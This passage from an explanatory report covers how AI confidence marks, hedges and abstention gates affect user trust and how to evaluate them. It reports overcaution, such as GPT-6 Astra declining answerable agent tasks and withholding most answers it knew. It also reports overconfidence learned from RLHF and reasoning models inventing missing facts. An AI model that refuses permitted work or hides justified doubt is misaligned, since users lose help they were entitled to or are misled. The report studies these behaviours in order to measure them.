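People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks precise. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence of 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Even a perfectly calibrated number can mislead a reader who assumes this.

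In a June 2025 experiment, the same researchers showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose, correctly or incorrectly. Some screenshots had a mark showing high or low confidence, which could be a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence beside source icons. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of 5 when the mark showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The form of the mark made no significant difference to this rating.

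That is a very small effect for such different marks. It might be larger for regular users, who could compare marks across answers. The experiment measured beliefs, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted differently.

More detailed uncertainty marks aren't necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares marks on tokens, on relations and on the whole output. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more often without improving their ability to detect errors. Marks on relations or on the whole output made people less confident in their own final answers, and marks on relations also reduced link clicks and web searches. People may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking, or assumed that anything unmarked was safe. Warren and colleagues, however, cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to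 reject more correct responses.

### The same hedge in different languages

For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

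When GPT-4o had to express its confidence, 59% of the expressions it produced in Japanese were weak, a far higher share than in English. But the bilingual participants relied more on the Japanese expressions than on the English ones, whether weak, moderate or strong. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so readers may take it as politeness or habit rather than doubt. A developer who translated English hedges directly would give the Japanese answers more force than intended.

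Rathi and colleagues combine reliance on strong expressions with how often GPT-4o is wrong when it uses them:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relying on strong expressions | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o answers with strong expressions that are wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated overreliance | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row is weaker evidence than the reliance figures because it is the product of the other two rows, not an observed rate. It combines reliance measured on geography questions with error rates from exam questions, and it assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. The participants never saw the answers, so they couldn't reject an implausible one.

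Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers, which state no level of confidence, even more than on answers that express strong confidence.

### Whether people want hedges

Yona and colleagues (2026) consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers and may see constant hedging as incompetence. The experiment by Kim and colleagues provides some evidence for this. First-person hedges on half of the answers lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges didn't lower it (3.36), but they did less to improve accuracy.

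In a survey of 1,000 chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways they checked answers. The degree of doubt may also matter. Rathi and colleagues cite Xu, Song and Lee (2025), who found that a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust.

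A preference for confidence could also affect what models learn in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. The usual reward model sets the probability that people choose response 1 over response 2 to σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards and σ is the logistic function. Suppose people who can't check the facts choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged version 60% of the time. The plain version's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, whether or not the answer is right. Training would push the model to drop its hedges, even justified ones.

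The evidence that people's preference for confident wording makes models overconfident is mostly indirect. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which models became more overconfident after training on human preferences, but that doesn't show that the preference for confident wording was the cause. Steyvers and colleagues propose the same explanation as a hypothesis. They also suggest that after giving an answer, a model may just continue with the text most likely to follow it, which is usually a confident defence.

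The effect of expressed confidence on ratings may depend on whether raters know if the answer is right. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants who did not yet know rated responses with high confidence marks more favourably. Once they learned the truth, correctness mattered far more than the type of mark. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high marks and 0.41 after low ones, although part of that difference is probably because trust started higher with high marks. Developers could therefore weaken the incentive for false confidence by telling raters whether each answer is right before they choose.

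Yona and colleagues answer the objection that hedges annoy readers by saying that a model needn't hedge constantly. It could flag one date or one line of code and state the rest plainly. The running example supports selective hedging even if hedges don't annoy anyone. For group A, hedging the 400 doubtful answers reduced harm by 165 points. If the model also hedged the other 600 and group A reacted in the same way, the group would reject 162 more right answers and accept only 24 fewer wrong ones. That would add 90 points of harm, so hedging every answer would reduce harm by only 75 points in total. Readers would probably start to ignore a warning that appeared on every answer, which would shrink the reduction further.

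It is less clear whether occasional hedges also do less to put people off using a system. Kim and colleagues hedged half of the answers in both hedging groups, so their results can't show how willingness to use a system changes with the number of hedges. A direct test would vary that number while keeping the answers otherwise the same, and would record which answers people accept and whether they want to keep using the system.

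## Testing a gate on new data and for side effects

A gate can do well on the questions used to build it and badly on new ones, as happened when filters calibrated on TriviaQA were applied to NQ-Open. A change that makes a model more careful about obscure facts can also make it worse at unrelated tasks. To catch both problems, a developer needs to test the gate on new questions, grade the withheld answers as well as the released ones, and test the model on ordinary tasks.

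### The order of an evaluation

1. Split the graded questions into three sets: one to train the confidence estimator, one to calibrate its scores and choose the threshold, and one for the final test.
2. Write down the thresholds, the error costs and the planned comparisons before opening the test set.
3. Run every system on the same test questions, including a cheap baseline.
4. Grade all the answers, including those the gate withheld.
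5. Report the results at several error costs, with intervals.

Terven and colleagues followed most of this procedure. They removed test questions that matched earlier ones, named five comparisons in advance and kept the final version from every training run instead of picking the best. They trained the answering model at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 but tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. They point out that anyone who chooses a new training method after seeing these results will need a new test set.

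Fixing the choices in advance guards against lucky results. Suppose ten gates each have a true risk of 5%, and a developer tests each one on 59 released answers. The chance that at least one gate makes no errors is 39%, so a developer who reports only the best gate will often report a fluke. When a language model grades the answers, training and testing should also use different judges. Zhang and colleagues did this so that a system couldn't score well on the test by exploiting the training judge's mistakes.

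Testing both gates on the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a new gate releases 600 answers in the running example, like the old one, but only 45 errors instead of 60. If each gate had its own 1,000 questions, the difference would be 15 errors plus or minus about 20, which could easily be chance. On shared questions, the difference depends only on the errors that one gate releases and the other withholds. If the new gate withholds 20 errors that the old one released and releases 5 that the old one withheld, the difference is 15 plus or minus 10.

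Terven and colleagues calculated such intervals with a paired bootstrap. They drew 10,000 random samples of questions from the test set, allowing repeats within a sample, and recomputed the difference between two methods on each one. Because they made five comparisons, they used 99% intervals to keep the overall confidence at 95%. Their selector improved utility on TriviaQA by 0.018, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.026.

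For a filter, the developer can calculate the score at any error penalty from one set of graded answers. A model that decides for itself whether to answer needs a separate run for each penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), adding a line to the prompt about how to abstain raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 0.75. This increase doesn't show that the models followed the threshold, because raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. These models had little room to abstain more often, but abstention rose by at most 3.4 points in four others that abstained 38% to 66% of the time.

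### How many answers a claim needs

A test with no errors needs 59 released answers to show at 95% confidence that selective risk is below 5%, by the formula used earlier for guaranteed thresholds. A gate with a true selective risk of 5% would release 59 correct answers in a row only 4.85% of the time.

Each error raises the number required. With one error, the test needs 93 released answers, because the chance that a gate with a 5% risk makes at most one error in 93 is

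0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92 ≈ 0.0085 + 0.0415 = 0.0500,

which is just under 0.05 before rounding.

| Errors among released answers | Released answers needed to show a risk below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 3 | 153 |
| 5 | 208 |
| 10 | 336 |

A good gate may fail if the developer tests it on only the minimum number of answers. A gate with a true risk of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 answers without an error. With 208 released answers and up to five errors allowed, its chance of passing would be about 98%.

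These are counts of released answers, so a gate with 60% coverage needs about 100 questions to release 59, and one with 20% coverage needs about 300. At its stricter threshold, Terven and colleagues' recalibrated filter released two answers, both right, which is compatible with a risk as high as 78%. Asking each question three times doesn't triple the effective sample size, because a model's answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

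The sample size for the suppression rate is the number of answers that would have been right without the gate. In the running example, the gate suppresses 210 of 750 such answers, or 28%, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 31%. With 100 questions and 75 right answers, the interval would run from about 18% to 38%.

### Logging what the gate withholds

Users of the example gate can't tell from the answers they see how many of the 400 withheld answers were right. The system therefore has to store each withheld answer with its confidence and the threshold in use, so that graders can check a random sample later. If a gate acts before the model writes an answer, there is no answer to store, so the developer has to generate the missing answers for a sample of questions.

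If the model itself abstains, an evaluator needs the paired runs described earlier, with and without the option to abstain. *FinCutBench* (2026) compares such runs on 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance from January to September 2026:

| Model | Right when it must choose | Answered when it may abstain | Right when it may abstain | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 98.4% |
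| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 12.6% | 9.5% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 52.2% |

Astra looks nearly perfect in the last column, but it withheld about 93% of the answers it got right when forced to choose. Some of those right answers were lucky guesses among four options. If Astra guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer a question, it could answer about 38% of the questions, and it still withheld about nine-tenths of those answers. Without the forced-choice run, an evaluator could easily have concluded that Astra could answer almost nothing about the subject.

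### When the grader is wrong

Grading mistakes affect risk and suppression differently. The table applies three imperfect graders to the running example:

| Grader | Measured risk | Measured suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10% | 28% |
| Rejects 10% of right answers | 19% | 28% |
| Rejects 5% of released right answers and 20% of withheld ones | 14.5% | 25% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 9% | 30% |

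If the grader rejects right answers at the same rate everywhere, the measured risk nearly doubles but suppression stays the same, because the counts of released and withheld right answers fall in the same proportion. The error in the third row is more worrying because it makes the gate seem to suppress fewer right answers than it does. Doubtful answers may be harder to grade, for instance because they concern obscure subjects whose answer keys list fewer valid spellings.

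Terven and colleagues audited 150 responses that software had graded by exact matching. Of the 62 responses marked wrong, 40 were right, 19 were wrong and three were unclear. The audit confirmed all 64 responses marked right and all 24 abstentions. The sample wasn't random, so these figures don't give the error rate for the whole test. Correcting the audited grades barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA, because the mistakes affected both the selector and the method it was compared with. Such mistakes can distort the measured utility of a single system more, because they don't cancel out as they do in a comparison.

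An audit should split both released and withheld answers into those marked right and those marked wrong, and sample each of the four groups separately. For the grader in the third row, 87 released and 232 withheld answers are marked wrong. Suppose reviewers check 50 of each and find that 16 of the released ones and 9 of the withheld ones are actually right. Scaling up gives about 28 and 42 misgraded answers, which corrects the risk to 9.8% and the suppression rate to 28%, assuming reviewers find no errors among the answers marked right. The correction is rough because 9 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 31%, which puts the suppression rate between 26% and 31%.

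Reviewers shouldn't see the automatic grade or whether the gate released the answer. Terven and colleagues hid both, but only one person reviewed the labels, which ChatGPT had proposed. Two people working independently would give stronger evidence.

### Signals that don't transfer

A confidence signal that works on one set of questions may fail on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares self-verification with two scores that need no extra model call. In self-verification, a form of P(True), the model judges the option it has just chosen. The other two scores are the average and the sum of the log probabilities of the option's tokens.

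The table shows error rates for Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions:

| Score | ARC, 80% coverage | ARC, 50% coverage | TruthfulQA, 80% coverage | TruthfulQA, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 36.9% | 36.2% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| Self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 39.5% | 35.1% |
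| Total log probability | 23.5% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 25.7% |

Self-verification looks like a large improvement on ARC when compared with the average alone, but the total had a lower error rate at 80% coverage and needed no second call. On TruthfulQA, the total was better at both coverage levels. Part of the total's lead may come from better answers, because it was also used to choose them, while self-verification judged answers chosen by the average.

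Other models did worse. TinyLlama's self-verification had an AUROC of 0.36 on TruthfulQA, so a gate that used it would withhold right answers more readily than wrong ones. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, rewording the verification prompt lowered the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.62 to 0.55. The five models in the study are small and old, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. However, there is still a risk of choosing a weak baseline, and a signal still needs to be tested on each kind of question the gate will receive. An overall figure can hide poor performance on a particular group, a problem that group-conditional guarantees address.

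### Measures that silence can satisfy

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, show how a test of logical consistency can reward a model for not committing itself. They gave four small models some premises and a conclusion, then asked two questions: does the conclusion follow, and does its opposite follow? A consistent model shouldn't say yes to both. If p and q are the probabilities of a yes to each question, the contradiction score is

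max(0, p + q − 1).

A model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 scores 0.5. A model with p = q = 0.1 scores 0, the best possible score, even though it supports neither conclusion. Mohammad and Hasan therefore also report p + q, which they call the commitment score, and the share of cases in which the model clearly favors one side.

On 204 logic problems, Qwen2.5 3B had a low average contradiction score (0.025) but took a side on only 7.4% of them, or about 15 problems. TinyLlama took a side on 79.4% but contradicted itself to some degree on every problem. Ranking by consistency alone would put Qwen first. Taking no side is sometimes correct, though, because some premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. Coverage, the share of problems on which a model takes a side, is therefore more informative when reported with the share that have a definite answer.

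A simple way to find such measures is to include a system that never answers. If it comes first on a measure, that measure needs a coverage figure beside it.

### Questions that should get no answer

A model should abstain on some questions no matter how confident it is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets covering unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intentions.

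They tested 20 models, all now old. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, they compared two reasoning models with the models these were built from. Abstention on questions that called for it fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that such models represent internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

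Kirichenko and colleagues used a language model to detect abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Detection errors can greatly distort a low abstention rate. If the detector missed 12% of abstentions and mistook 12% of other responses for abstentions, a model that abstained on 50 of 1,000 questions would appear to abstain on 158.

Newer models abstain more, but not always for the right reason. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 194 multiple-choice questions twice, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included an option to abstain.

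| Model | Abstains with the right option present | Abstains with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Astra abstained on 74.1% of the unanswerable versions, but it abstained almost as often when a right answer was available. A test with only unanswerable versions would have made this rate look good. Across eight models, removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable. A model can't detect that the right option is missing if it lacks the obscure fact being tested, so gaps in knowledge may explain part of the small increase. Also, no expert checked the questions.

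An evaluation should pair answerable and unanswerable versions of the same question and report the results for each type separately. If it combines them, correct abstentions on the unanswerable questions can hide cases where the gate suppresses useful answers to the answerable ones.

### Side effects on other tasks

Yona and colleagues warn that training a model to refuse obscure questions often makes it evasive about well-known facts, or less helpful in reasoning, coding and creative work. They recommend measuring this damage but don't measure it themselves. Che and colleagues' experiment shows how severe it can be, since penalties on hard questions made a small model stop answering easy ones. A separate filter leaves the model unchanged, so it can do this damage only where the developer applies it.

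The basic test is to run the old and new systems on the same ordinary tasks:

- **Easy facts:** how often the new system declines or hedges an answer that the old one reliably got right. To show at 95% confidence that this happens less than 1% of the time, a test needs 299 questions without a single case.
- **Coding:** how many programs pass their tests, counting refusals and unfinished code as failures.
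- **Reasoning:** how many final answers are right, including problems that the system gives up on.
- **Writing:** which version readers prefer when they don't know which system wrote it, and how many needless warnings it contains.

Agents may also respond to doubt by searching or using other tools unnecessarily. Yona and colleagues suggest penalizing an agent for looking up facts it already knows, even if its final answer is right. To find those facts, an evaluator can first ask the model each question several times without tools. If the model always answers correctly and the fact is stable, it shouldn't need to search. The same test should include facts the model doesn't know, since an agent that never searches would otherwise get a perfect score.

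An agent can also give up too early. In *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests agents on satellite images, GPT-6 Astra declined 38.8% of the runs on questions that required recognizing something in an image, usually after two or three tool calls and without viewing an image. On the subset that needed a map, it declined 58.5% of the runs and got 98.0% of the rest right, so it answered about 41% of all runs correctly. GPT-6 Sol was right less often when it answered (77.9%) but declined only 8.1% of the runs, so it answered about 72% correctly overall. At least 12 of the 25 recognition questions that Astra declined every time were answerable, because Claude Opus 5.5 reliably solved them.

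Referrals to human reviewers need a similar check. In the running example, 210 of the 400 reviews look unnecessary in hindsight, but nobody could have known in advance which ones. An evaluation should therefore compare the cost of all the reviews with the errors they prevent and the correct answers they recover.

### The smallest useful report

A report on a gate should contain at least these figures, with values from the running example where it has them:

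- the released answers that were right and wrong (540 and 60) and the withheld answers that were right and wrong (210 and 190), from which readers can calculate coverage, risk, suppression and the score at any error cost;
- 95% intervals for selective risk (about 8% to 13%) and suppression (about 25% to 31%);
- the same four counts for a cheap confidence signal at the same coverage;
- the number of grades the audit checked and overturned, separately for released and withheld answers;
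- abstention rates on matched answerable and unanswerable questions;
- the change in results on ordinary tasks, including needless searches and referrals if the system is an agent.
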